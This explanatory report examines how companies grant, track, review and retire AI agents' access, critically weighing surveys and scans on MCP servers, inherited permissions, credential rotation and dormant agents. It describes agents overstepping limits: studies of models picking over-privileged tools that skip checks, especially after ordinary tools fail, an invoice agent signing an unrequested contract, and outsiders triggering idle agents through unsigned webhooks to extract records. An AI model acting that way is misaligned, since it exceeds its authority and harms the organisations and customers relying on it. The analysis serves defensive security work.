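Padilla also found 687 tools that appeared to run commands on the server's machine without authentication, which could let a stranger take over the machine. Padilla identified them from their names, descriptions and input formats, and did not try harmful commands. One server can have many such tools, so the number of servers is more informative. Of the 464 servers scanned, Padilla gave 41 (about 9%) the top severity rating and describes them as the servers with unauthenticated command execution.

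Three days later, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared, which suggests that many were short-lived experiments. But only 9 of the 41 most dangerous servers had disappeared, so such experiments do not account for most of the serious exposure.

Neither study shows how much company data agents reach. Servers on laptops or inside company networks don't answer a scan from the internet, and Padilla notes that local servers may be the majority. The studies also cover only some of the public servers. Padilla cites a May 2026 count of about 21,000 public MCP endpoints by Censys, a company that scans the internet. Applying the 40.55% to that total gives about 8,500 open servers, but this estimate assumes that the servers Zhou and colleagues missed resemble the ones they found.

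### Which fields account for the tool calls

Unlike the studies of tools, usage data shows what agents are working on. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls in Anthropic's sample, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. Stein's download data is even more concentrated in technical work, with about 90% of downloads going to servers mainly for software development and other IT tasks.

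Tasks with many calls weigh more in Anthropic's sample. If a coding task took 50 calls and a refund took five, equal shares of calls would mean ten refunds for every coding task. An agent might also query a customer database only once a day and still be able to read all of it. So the small shares for finance and sales don't show that few companies have given agents access to financial or sales data.

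Build pipelines often hold the credentials for releasing software, so an agent that can change a pipeline may be able to change a company's live systems without connecting to them directly. A large share of agent use being for coding therefore doesn't mean that agents are mostly kept away from live business systems.

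## Whose permissions do agents use, and do they hold more than they need?

An agent uses an account's permissions to access a customer database or a build pipeline. Companies often give it an existing account, because setting up a new one takes time and someone has to decide what it may do. The agent can then do everything the account allows, including things the account's owner never did.

### How an agent inherits access

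Suppose the online shop's senior support employee connects the agent to the order system:

1. The employee logs in and clicks "allow", and the order system issues a token for the employee's account.
2. The agent's software stores the token and attaches it to every request.
3. When a request arrives, the order system looks up what the employee's account may do. If the action is on the list, the request goes through.

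The order system does not take into account what the employee has done in the past, so the old permission to change payment details is still on the list even if the employee has forgotten about it. The employee would need a reason to open an unfamiliar screen to use it, whereas the agent only has to send one more request. The agent's permissions also change with the employee's. If the shop promotes the employee to team leader, the agent gets a team leader's permissions the same day.

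An agent can sometimes do less than its account allows. The token may permit only some of the account's actions. The agent also needs a tool that can make the request, so an agent that can only look up orders cannot change payment details, whichever login it uses. But a general tool, such as a browser or a command line, can make almost any request that the account allows.

A shared service account gives an agent the permissions of every other program that uses it. Suppose the shop runs its stock updates and invoicing through one account, and then also connects the agent to it. The agent can now change prices and read billing records. If a developer later adds a permission to issue credit notes for the invoicing program, the agent gets that too. Removing permissions the agent shouldn't have is hard, because it may break one of the other programs.

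Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and an explicit purpose, and limiting its roles to the resources and data it needs. Even then, an agent's permissions can cover more than its task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoice processing running. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's payment permissions, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

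### Which accounts agents use

Baron asked how an organisation typically represents an agent's identity when the agent acts. Respondents could give several answers:

| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

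A workload identity belongs to a running program, which may be the agent alone or a whole application that contains an agent. So we can't tell from the top row how many organisations can separate their agents from other software.

Between 43% and 74% of surveyed organisations have agents on a shared account or a person's identity, depending on how far the two groups overlap. Baron concludes that most agents borrow an identity, but the survey counted organisations, not agents. A company with 200 agents on dedicated identities and one on an employee's login would appear in the rows for both dedicated and personal identities.

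EMA's survey of larger firms seems to show less credential sharing. Mascellino reports that 54.5% require unique identities for all agents and enforce the rule, 32.2% have the rule but enforce it inconsistently, and only 3% say that agents share or inherit credentials. The two surveys can be reconciled because EMA's question put each firm in one category, so a firm with a rule and many exceptions would fall into the 32.2%. If the firms that claim to enforce the rule really do, agents could be sharing credentials at anywhere from 3% to 45.5% of the firms in EMA's sample.

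Baron also asked how organisations determine what an agent may access. Only 18% said access depends on the agent's own permissions. Another 25% use predefined rules or automation logic, 23% use the permissions of the person making the request, 11% rely on a shared account, and 4% don't explicitly limit access. A further 16% were unsure.

Using the requester's permissions is sometimes the safer design, so the 18% is less worrying than it sounds. If a junior employee asks a search assistant about salaries, the assistant should find only what that employee is allowed to see. An assistant with its own broad account might return the whole payroll file. Predefined rules can also be stricter than an account's permissions. The more worrying group is the 31% who rely on a shared account, set no explicit limit or don't know.

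In answer to a third question, 52% of respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system, though only 19% said "often". Another 29% said "rarely or never", and 19% were unsure. In its earlier survey for Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance found that nearly half of organisations were extending access models designed for people to their agents, which may be one way agents inherit such access.

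### Telling an agent's actions from a person's

When an agent uses an employee's login, the log records its actions under the employee's name. The Cloud Security Alliance promoted Baron's survey with a press release on this problem, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). The headline figure of 68% covers everyone who did not answer "very clearly", so it counts organisations that can usually tell the difference among those that cannot.

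In the same survey, 69% said they could trace an agent's actions, with 25% agreeing strongly and 44% somewhat. Under the press release's rule, which counts only the top answer, 75% of organisations would be unable to trace their agents' actions. If "somewhat" answers also counted, as they do in the 69%, the share unable to distinguish agents from people would presumably be well below 68%.

At least 37% of respondents must have given both answers (68 + 69 − 100), which don't necessarily contradict each other. If the shop finds a wrong refund logged under the employee's name, it can immediately trace the refund to the employee's account, but it can't tell whether the employee or the agent issued it. If the agent has its own account and takes requests from the whole support team, the shop knows that the agent issued the refund, but not who asked for it.

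A company therefore needs both pieces of information in the same record. OpenAI recommends audit evidence that connects whoever started the work to the agent, the task, the action and its effect. Baron's two separate questions don't show how many organisations have such a record, but few seem sure of having one, since no more than a quarter strongly agreed even with the statement about tracing.

### Tool servers that lend out their access

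An agent can use a tool server's access as well as an account's. For example, if the server holds the credential for a shop's payment system, requests from every agent reach the payment system under the server's identity.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, studied what happens when a second program calls the same MCP server. They found three designs. Some servers perform no authorization check. Many check once, store the result and accept later calls from any program that can reach them. A smaller number tie authorization to the caller and require it again for each new caller. Under the first two designs, a second agent doesn't need to steal a credential to use access that a person approved only for the first.

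The team analysed 6,137 servers, mainly by tracing their code from an incoming tool call to a sensitive operation, and ran tool calls where the code alone was inconclusive. They classed 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure because authorization was missing, cached or reused. Among servers for developers, the share was 52%. They separately checked 87 popular open-source projects related to MCP and found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

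The 46.4% figure measures how people write these servers, but the danger in practice depends on who can reach them. If one person runs a server on a laptop for a single agent, a stored authorization does little harm unless another program on the laptop calls the server. If several agents in a company share a server, the least trusted agent may get the same access as the most trusted.

A server can also reach files that have nothing to do with its tools. As Bühler and colleagues showed with their weather example, a server on a user's computer often runs with all the user's privileges. Approving a tool call does not limit which files the server can open. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,806 servers by function from a catalogue of 21,097. They flagged 787 of the 4,806 (16.4%) that could work with files even though their category had nothing to do with file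 access.

That 16.4% is only a rough screen. A tool that gives an agent a memory, for example, has a good reason to save notes to disk. To get stronger evidence, the researchers ran selected servers with a dummy credential file placed outside the area that the tool needed. They confirmed 150 cases in which a tool could return information from outside its proper scope and a sandbox prevented it. Two of the flaws they disclosed were in Anthropic's own server for Git, the version-control system. The researchers chose promising candidates for these tests, so the 150 cases confirm that the problem exists but can't be used to estimate what share of servers have it.

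### How much of an employee's access goes unused

The more permissions an employee leaves unused, the more extra access an agent gets from that employee's account. The largest attempt to measure this, a study by Oso and Cyera, found that 96% of permissions went unused over 90 days.

Oso defines a permission as an action combined with a type of resource, such as reading documents or deleting reports. An employee who can read 500 sales records and opens one of them has used 100% of that permission. In Oso's worked example, a sales operations manager has eight permissions, including viewing, editing, deleting, exporting and sharing sales opportunities. Over 90 days the manager views 15 opportunities and edits three, which counts as using two of the eight permissions, or 25%. Unopened documents therefore don't explain the 96%. A separate measure of data use shows that workers touched 9% of the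 sensitive data they could reach.

Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) finds that people who actively use an application exercise 17% of their permissions in it. Most of the unused 96% belongs to people who don't use the application at all. The 17% figure is more relevant to agents, because an employee who connects an agent to an application probably uses that application. The agent would then inherit about six times as many permissions as the employee exercises (1 ÷ 0.17). The 4% of all permissions that are used would suggest 25 times as many, but that is a better guide only if a company connects the agent to every application the employee could open.

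Some unused permissions are still needed. A 90-day window can miss access used for annual accounts, cover for a colleague on leave, or emergency repairs. Cyera's advice that companies can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing" is too optimistic, because an accountant may need that access in January. But an agent that helps with daily work rarely needs such permissions, so leaving them out of its account causes much less disruption than taking them away from the employee.

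The sample consists of organisations that already pay for access or data security. *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), by Oso's chief executive Graham Neray, argues that the average company is almost certainly worse than these. That may be right, but some companies buy security tools because their permissions are unusually bad. Neray also had a stake in the result, since Oso sells software for restricting agents' permissions. In Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, he says he promised the team a shaved head if the hypothesis of widespread excess proved wrong.

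An average also hides which permissions the employee holds. The study found that 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data, 13% could export it, and 13% had access to regulated data such as health and financial records. (Cyera's account appears to say that 31% can modify or delete *regulated* data, which is impossible if only 13% can reach it. Oso applies the 31% to sensitive data.)

This is partly because companies grant permissions in bundles. More than 80% of the access in the study came through static profiles, which gain permissions as jobs change and companies add software. In Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records, the "Modify All Data" permission lets its holder read, change and delete every record. Most organisations gave administrator access to around 5% of users, but several gave it to nearly 30%. An agent connected by an administrator could do far more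 damage than expected from the averages of 17% and 4%.

The study did not cover agents, but the press release includes a prediction that they "will exercise every capability available to them". An agent that handles refunds has no particular reason to delete sales reports, so inheriting permission to delete them increases the damage it could do in the worst case more than it changes what it does on an ordinary day. Researchers have tested how often agents actually use permissions they don't need.

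### Do models choose more powerful tools than they need?

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested which tools 11 models chose in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had a task and six tools that could each complete it, three with ordinary privileges and three with more than the task needed. In one scenario, the agent has to change the manager listed for an employee. The ordinary tools do this through the usual personnel process, with its checks and notifications, while one of the powerful tools skips them by writing directly to the employee database.

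The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a maintenance message, but a second call would have worked. The agent had five turns, and the researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small open models had the highest rates, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and Llama-3.1-8B at 55.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%. Because rates vary so much between models, "6 of 11 models" is a poor guide for a company that runs one particular agent. All 11 models were available by June 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

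GPT-5.2 used powerful tools much more often after ordinary tools failed. It chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, after one ordinary tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. An agent that looks careful in a demonstration, where everything works, may therefore be less careful during an outage. Outages are also a bad time to bypass normal checks, because people are busy and systems may already be in an odd state.

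The test probably overstates how often this happens in daily work, because ordinary tools don't fail on every first call and most agents don't have an unnecessarily powerful alternative for each task. But the scoring is lenient, because a scenario did not count as over-privileged if the model tried all three ordinary tools once before using a powerful one, even though a simple retry would have succeeded.

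Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, pointed out this gap and tried a simple remedy. They ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a privilege label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. Labels in the same format that gave the tool's response time had no such effect, so the models were evidently responding to the privilege information and not just to extra text.

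On most models, however, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until the ordinary ones had failed. Adding an instruction to follow least privilege worked better. With both measures, the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool rose on seven of the eight models, in the best case from 18.8% to 51.1%. Even in that case, the agent either used a powerful tool or didn't finish in nearly half the scenarios. A company can avoid relying on the model's choice by removing the powerful permission from the agent's account.

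### What companies say about their own agents

The surveys suggest that many companies haven't removed such permissions. In Baron's survey, 74% agreed that agents often get more access than necessary (53% somewhat and 21% strongly). The statement was about agents in general, so respondents may have had other companies in mind. When Baron asked about their own organisation, 57% were at least moderately confident that its agents had clearly defined identities and suitable access, but only 17% were very confident.

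EMA's survey is more useful because it asked about a specific practice. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) gives the full breakdown of how firms grant access to agents:

| How the firm grants access | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Only the access the task requires | 32.7% |
| Broad standing access, reviewed periodically | 38.1% |
| Broad access, rarely or never reviewed | 7.9% |
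| Full permissions of whoever deployed the agent | Nearly 11% |
| No consistent process | Almost 9% |

Cequence contrasted the first row with another result, that 94% of respondents were confident their agents did not have more access than they needed. But the 94% combines 48.5% who were very confident with 45.5% who were only somewhat confident. Someone whose firm grants broad access and reviews it every few months could reasonably be "somewhat confident" that it isn't excessive. We can be sure of a mismatch only for the roughly 16% of all respondents (48.5 + 67.3 − 100) who must have been both very confident and in the first row, though the true share may well be higher.

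Cequence also overstated how common broad access is. It announced that the remaining two-thirds "run on broad standing permissions", but only the second and third rows of the table describe such access, and they total 46%. Cequence's security chief said 33% of *agents* had least privilege, but the survey counted firms.

Even with these corrections, the table is better evidence than Baron's 74% that agents hold more permissions than they need. Two-thirds of respondents chose something other than least privilege, and they had little reason to admit to a lax practice that their firm didn't have. The "nearly 11%" row may be the most serious. If an administrator deploys an assistant and it keeps the administrator's permissions, any employee who can use the assistant may be able to use those permissions too. This is much riskier than the arrangement in Baron's survey where an agent uses the permissions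 of the person making the request.

Tenable (2026), a security vendor, scanned cloud settings and found that 18% of organisations had over-privileged roles that Amazon's AI services could take on. A role is a set of permissions that software can use without a person's login. The scan doesn't rely on opinion, but it covers only one cloud provider's AI services, and an agent may never have used a role that was available to an AI service. The 18% therefore doesn't contradict the higher survey figures, which cover every kind of system an agent might use.

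### Do over-privileged agents cause more incidents?

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) reports an incident rate of 76% among organisations whose AI had more access than it needed, compared with 17% among those whose AI had only the access it needed. Teleport sells software that controls access to infrastructure, and it commissioned Eleven Market Research to interview 205 security and infrastructure leaders by telephone in December 2025. Their organisations had from 500 to more than 10,000 employees, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* describes the respondents as based in the United States.

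The survey covered "AI in infrastructure", which includes agents but also chat tools for technical staff, compliance automation and software that detects incidents. Of all respondents, 35% reported a confirmed AI-related incident and another 24% suspected one. The 76% and 17% figures appear to include both confirmed and suspected incidents.

The labels "over-privileged" and "least privilege" also seem to be based on a comparison with human access, rather than on what the AI needs. Teleport asked how the access of AI systems compared with what a person doing the same task would get, and 51% said that AI had slightly more and 19% significantly more. The report then compares organisations whose AI had "more access than needed" with the rest, but gives no separate question about need. It seems to have used the same question for both. If those 70% of organisations had an incident rate of 76% and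 the other 30% had a rate of 17%, the overall rate would be 58%, close to the 59% that Teleport reports.

If so, the "least privilege" group is everyone who did not say that AI had more access than a person. An agent with the same permissions as an employee would count as having least privilege, even though Oso and Cyera's data suggests that employee accounts hold many permissions nobody uses.

The gap is too large to be a fluke of sampling, but its size is uncertain. The smaller group would have had only about 61 organisations, so the 17% represents roughly ten of them, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 2.5 to 8. The ratio also compares the shares of organisations that had any incident, whereas Teleport (2026) announced "4.5x more security incidents". The published figures don't give the number of incidents.

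Teleport's announcement also says that over-privileged systems "drive" the higher rate. There are several other ways to get the same pattern:

- **More AI.** Organisations that use AI heavily have more chances of an incident, and may also be more likely to have granted broad access in a hurry. With an independent 2% yearly risk per system, an organisation with nine systems has a 17% chance of at least one incident, and one with 71 has a 76% chance. That would reproduce Teleport's result with no difference in risk per system.
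- **Size and industry.** Large organisations tend to have more AI systems, more old accounts and more complicated permissions. Incident rates in the survey ran from 84% in financial services and 79% in software down to 36% in media and entertainment, so a different mix of industries could account for part of the gap.
- **Better detection.** An organisation that monitors its AI closely is more likely to discover both excess permissions and incidents. One that doesn't look may report neither.
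- **General security maturity.** Companies that restrict AI access probably do other things well, such as testing changes and replacing old credentials. Organisations that relied heavily on passwords and long-lived keys had an incident rate of 67%, against 47% for the others.
- **Hindsight.** After an incident, people investigate what the AI could access and often conclude that it was too much. The incident then affects the answer about access, instead of the other way round.

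Another Teleport result makes the first explanation more plausible. Organisations that were confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. Confidence alone is unlikely to cause incidents. It seems more likely that confident organisations use more AI. If they also grant it more access, the amount of AI could explain both results.

Teleport calls access the most predictive factor it found, ahead of industry, maturity and confidence. But a big gap on one factor doesn't show how much would remain after accounting for the others. Teleport would have to compare organisations in the same industry with similar size, monitoring and numbers of AI systems, and its sample is too small to do this well. If the "least privilege" group were spread evenly over seven industries, it would have about nine organisations in each.

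Least privilege very likely still prevents some incidents, because an agent cannot delete a database that its account has no permission to delete. It should also limit the damage from others. But it doesn't stop an agent from issuing a wrong refund within its limits, and Teleport's figures don't separate incidents that least privilege could prevent from those it couldn't. A company could better estimate the effect by restricting a random half of its agents to the permissions their tasks require and comparing incidents per task between the two halves.

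## Who owns an agent's access, and is it ever reviewed or removed?

Permissions last until they expire or someone removes them. Suppose the online shop gives its support agent its own account with narrow permissions, and the developer who set it up leaves a year later. IT disables the developer's login because the developer is on HR's list of departing staff. The agent's account isn't on that list, so it keeps its permissions even if no one uses the agent anymore, and the person who knew which permissions it needed is gone.

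A company can prevent this by recording each agent when it is created, naming an owner, reviewing its permissions, replacing its credentials and closing its account when it is no longer used. In surveys, companies report the early steps far more often than closing accounts.

### Creating an agent

In the survey for Token Security, 59% of organisations said they clearly document what an agent is for (Cloud Security Alliance, *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, 2026). In the sponsor's own account, Simko adds that 52% have a defined process for creating agents (*Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, 2026).

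An earlier survey by the same association found a much lower figure, 22%. *Firms lack confidence in securing AI-driven identities* (Williams, 2026) reports that the other 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities. Oasis Security, which sells software for governing machine and agent access, paid for the survey, which 383 IT and security professionals answered in August and September 2025. Much of the gap between 52% and 22% may exist because some teams have a defined process, such as a checklist, but no formally adopted policy. The Oasis question also covered removal, so a company with rules only for creation may have answered no.

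Over 16% of organisations in the Oasis survey didn't track when new AI identities were created, and 27% created and removed them entirely by hand, which is only practical with a small number of agents.

Setting up an agent's login properly can also take a while, which gives people who want an agent quickly a reason not to involve IT. Baron asked how much engineering time authentication takes for a typical agent, and 50% of respondents said at least a day, including 7% who said more than ten days. Another 32% didn't know.

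### Naming an owner

Baron also asked who is primarily responsible for deciding how agents authenticate and what they can access. Security teams were the most common answer (28%), followed by development or engineering (21%), IT (19%) and specialist identity teams (9%). Another 9% reported no clear owner.

The survey's figures don't support the headline of Help Net Security's article about it, *Who owns AI agent access? At most companies, nobody knows*. The five answers add up to 86%, so even if everyone in the remaining 14% was unsure, only 23% of organisations would lack a known owner.

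But the question was about which team sets the rules, so the 9% doesn't mean that the other 91% have an owner for each agent. A security team could be in charge of agents' access and still not know whom to ask about an agent that someone in marketing built. Respondents also worked in IT and security, and may have been inclined to name their own team.

The team that controls an agent's access is often not the one that answers for its mistakes. Security or IT controls access at 47% of organisations (28% + 19%), but only 28% hold security or IT responsible when an agent does something unintended. Another 25% hold developers responsible, 18% business or product owners, and 6% the person who started the work. So in at least 19% of organisations, security or IT controls access while responsibility for the agent's actions lies elsewhere, is shared or is unclear. This split can work well, since a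 sales manager knows what the sales agent is for and the security team knows what its permissions allow. It works badly if the manager can't change the permissions and the security team doesn't know the agent's purpose.

In the Oasis survey, a larger share of organisations, 51%, said their biggest problems were unclear ownership and excess permissions. That figure covers non-human identities in general and combines two problems, so it can't support the headline claim either.

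Palo Alto Networks' *How to Assess Maturity When Machine Identities Outnumber Humans 109:1* (2026) recommends a better measure, the percentage of machine identities with known owners. A company could calculate this for its agents if it had a complete list of them.

### Finding the agents

Many companies don't have such a list. In the Token Security survey, 82% of respondents had found previously unknown agents within a year, including 41% who had done so several times. According to Simko, the survey counted an "AI agent or autonomous workflow" created without the knowledge of security, IT or governance teams, so a script that an analyst scheduled to run overnight might qualify. Respondents most often found these agents in internal automation and scripting environments (51%), followed by language-model platforms with custom assistants and plugins (47%).

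The Cloud Security Alliance announced that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments", but respondents were reporting previously unknown agents that they had already found. A company that never looked would report none, so the 82% partly depends on how many companies searched.

EMA found that 47% of larger firms had no reliable inventory of their agents, but it counted only automated inventories as reliable. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, 53% had an automated central inventory, 18% kept one by hand and 28.2% had only partial visibility. A firm with 12 agents on a well-kept spreadsheet would fall into the 47%, so 28.2% is the safer figure for firms that know their list is incomplete.

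In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Strata, 21% of organisations had a real-time registry of agents and 32% had records that were not real-time. In total, 53% had some kind of list, compared with 71% in EMA's survey. EMA surveyed larger firms almost a year later, and all of them were at least evaluating agents. Many organisations in the Strata survey had no agents in production, so they had less need for a registry.

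Usage data doesn't depend on what survey respondents know, but the available data covers more than agents. *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes telemetry from 62 large enterprises that use the security company Reco. The four in five figure includes browser extensions and MCP servers, according to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*, so it isn't a share of agents. The same article reports that 79% of business applications were authorised, so these companies evidently had a working approval process that most AI tools had not gone through.

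### Reviewing permissions

In a permission review, the reviewer asks an account's owner which permissions the account still needs. If the account has no owner, the reviewer has to guess, and leaving a permission in place is safer for the reviewer because removing the wrong one may break something that works.

Simko reports that 68% of organisations periodically review permissions. But a review can only cover the agents a company knows about. It also doesn't guarantee narrow access, since the largest group in EMA's survey granted broad access and reviewed it periodically.

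Agents may miss the strictest reviews because security teams typically give "privileged" accounts the most attention, and a company's definition of "privileged" may not cover agents. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* reports a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne, which asked 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers which statement best matched their organisation's definition of a privileged identity. The most common choice, at 39%, was top-level IT administrators only. Only 15% chose the statement that covered any machine identity with access to sensitive data. Under the other definitions, an agent that can read every customer record might not count as privileged.

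A company with access rules may not apply them consistently to agents. In Baron's survey, 22% applied their access control framework to agents very consistently and 32% mostly consistently, while 14% did not apply it consistently at all.

*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) covers a survey for Syskit, which sells governance software for Microsoft 365. The survey included 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing before deploying AI tools such as Copilot. The other 57% had done a partial review or none, so "skip" in the headline is too strong for some of them. The 43% is only a rough guide to agents, because Copilot can also work as a search assistant that takes no actions.

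These reviews matter because such tools can bring up any file the user has permission to open, including files shared too widely years ago and since forgotten. A third of organisations had files shared with "Everyone", and 47% named ownerless teams, groups and sites as a key concern. So even an agent with a diligent owner may have access to data that nobody looks after.

In Syskit's survey, 91% of respondents said they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach, but only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access. Without a policy, organizations that can see an agent's access have no formal standard to check it against.

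### Replacing credentials

Replacing a credential regularly, which security teams call rotation, limits how long a stolen copy works. Baron asked how often organisations rotate the credentials their agents use:

| How often | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Continuously or at each use | 20% |
| Daily or weekly | 17% |
| Monthly or less often | 21% |
| Rarely or never | 9% |
| Unsure | 33% |

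"Monthly or less often" could mean every month or every three years, so the share of organisations that clearly rotate credentials slowly is between 9% and 30%, before counting any of the third who didn't know. Of those who knew, 55% rotated them at least weekly (37 ÷ 67), which is better than press coverage of agents' credentials would suggest.

The other widely quoted figures on rotation cover non-human identities in general. Besides the 8% of organisations that rotate more than three-quarters of these identities' credentials every 90 days, Greene reports that 59% rotate fewer than half. According to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*, another 15% don't know their rate. The remaining 18% or so presumably rotate between half and three-quarters.

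The SANS Institute turned this into a claim that 92% "fail to rotate the majority" of their non-human credentials on a 90-day cycle. The figure that fits that wording is 59%. The 92% covers everyone outside the top 8%, including the roughly 18% who do rotate the majority and the 15% who don't know. ITPro goes further, reporting that 92% of organisations fail to rotate credentials on a 90-day cycle, which implies that they rotate none.

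Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) reports that 34% of 5,000 organisations "regularly" rotate or audit service accounts and other non-human identities, meaning weekly or more often. Another 37.7% do so quarterly, which makes 72% at least quarterly. This seems to point the other way from the SANS result, but the two are compatible because Sophos asked how often organisations do the work, while SANS asked what share of credentials it covers. A company that changes one key a week and leaves a thousand others alone would look good in the Sophos survey and terrible in the SANS one. Sophos also counted audits that change nothing, and its non-human identities include sensors and cameras.

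ITPro cites fear of downtime as a common reason for not rotating keys. Suppose the shop's stock program, invoicing program and agent all use copies of one key. Whoever replaces it has to update all three, and any they miss will stop working. Leaving the key alone is tempting when nobody knows where the copies are.

In the Oasis survey, 24% of companies took more than a day to rotate or revoke a credential after a possible exposure. Short-lived tokens avoid much of this work because they expire without anyone having to find the copies. But in the survey for Strata, the most common ways for agents to authenticate were fixed API keys, usernames with passwords, and shared service accounts. Such keys may be hard to replace because they are embedded in agents' configurations, as Arrakis's scan found for the 19% of agents with keys and tokens that never expire, according to Pogorelec.

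### Retiring an agent

To retire its support agent, the shop would have to cancel whatever starts it, disable its account, revoke its tokens and keys, and delete any credentials that tool servers hold for it. If the agent used a shared account, the shop couldn't just disable that account and would have to work out which permissions only the agent had needed.

Only 21% of organisations in the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents, well under half the share with a process for creating them. Just 19% were highly confident that they fully retire agents they no longer need. Some of those without a formal process may still retire agents informally, which may be enough at a company with three agents and one administrator. But people have less reason to remove an old agent than to set up a new one, because usually nobody would benefit from the hour it takes to remove it.

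Abandoned pilots are an obvious source of leftover access. Mascellino reports that companies in EMA's survey had paused indefinitely or formally ended 30% of their agent pilots, and that security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of the stalled cases. EMA says that many pilots with credentials and access to live systems were not cleaned up, though "many" is hard to interpret without a number. If a company stops a pilot over security concerns but leaves its credentials in place, much of the risk remains.

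Most companies seem able to cut off an agent if they have to. In Baron's survey, only 7% had no clear way to revoke an agent's access, and 49% would revoke its active session tokens. Palo Alto Networks' maturity article says that only 37% of organisations *can* revoke an agent's credentials, but respondents to the underlying survey were asked which controls they *apply* over an agent's life. The bigger obstacle to retiring agents routinely is probably that nobody has the job of deciding when an agent is no longer needed.

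### Agents that no longer run

Arrakis's scan of its customers' systems gives the best evidence of what happens without that decision. About 76% of enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days.

Some of these agents were probably waiting for their next job. An agent that runs every 91 days will have been idle for more than 60 days about a third of the time, since (91 − 60) ÷ 91 = 0.34. So if a company had only quarterly agents and they ran on scattered dates, about a third would count as idle, not three-quarters. If they all ran at the end of the quarter, a scan just before that date would count all of them as idle. The 44% figure is more reliable, because an agent still running on a weekly, monthly or quarterly schedule can't have a gap of 180 days. Agents that run annually or are kept for emergencies can, but it would be surprising if they made up nearly half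 of all agents.

More seriously, people outside the company could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts the agent when it receives a request, without checking who sent it. In some cases, knowing the address was enough. The outsider doesn't need to steal credentials, because the agent uses the ones it already has.

If "dormant" means idle for 60 days, roughly 19% of enabled agents were both dormant and open to outsiders in this way (0.25 × 76%). Of all examined agents, 22.9% had some kind of unsecured trigger. That is similar to the share among dormant agents, so dormant agents don't seem to be much worse protected than active ones, but people are less likely to notice when a forgotten agent starts running.

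The harm an outsider could do depends on what the agent can do and whether it follows instructions in the incoming request. An outsider who starts an old agent that only emails a refund summary to the shop's manager would cause an unwanted email. If the agent can look up customers and follows the request's instructions, the outsider might get customer records out of it. Arrakis's published percentages don't separate these cases. They also count every agent equally, whether it is a trial assistant built in ten minutes or one with administrator rights.

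Arrakis's chief executive says that nobody removes anything because "in most companies nobody owns it". That is plausible, but the scan's idle times can't confirm it, since an agent may also sit idle because its named owner has forgotten about it.

### How many non-human identities per person?

Articles about ownerless agents often open with a ratio of non-human identities to people. Security Point Break's *The identity industry found a better customer* (2026) gives 25 to 50 as the usual claim at this year's EIC, an identity-industry conference, and mocks sellers who can't agree within a factor of three. The spread is wider still in figures from Veza (2024), Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025), CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* and Palo Alto Networks:

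| Source | Period | Non-human identities per human |
|---|---|---|
| Veza | Published May 2024 | 17 |
| Entro Security | First half of 2024 | 92 |
| Entro Security | First half of 2025 | 144 |
| CyberArk | 2025 | Over 80 |
| Palo Alto Networks | March–April 2026 | 109 |

Different definitions probably explain most of the difference between 17 and 92. Growth can't explain it, because both figures date from about the same time. Veza gives service accounts and similar identities as its examples, while Palo Alto Networks also lists secrets, certificates and tokens. An account with three credentials can count as one identity or four, which alone could turn a ratio of 20 to 1 into 80 to 1. *Machine identities outnumber humans* also takes the spread as a sign that the industry has no agreed definition. The methods differ too, as CyberArk and Palo Alto Networks surveyed decision-makers, few of whom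 can have counted their company's certificates.

That article presents the make-up of the 109 as more important than the total, because Palo Alto Networks says it includes 79 AI agents per human. This is very hard to believe, since a company with 1,000 employees would have 79,000 agents. EMA surveyed only firms with at least 1,000 employees, and describes many of them as running dozens of agents in production. Perhaps some respondents counted every short-lived agent started for a single subtask, or every employee's copy of an assistant.

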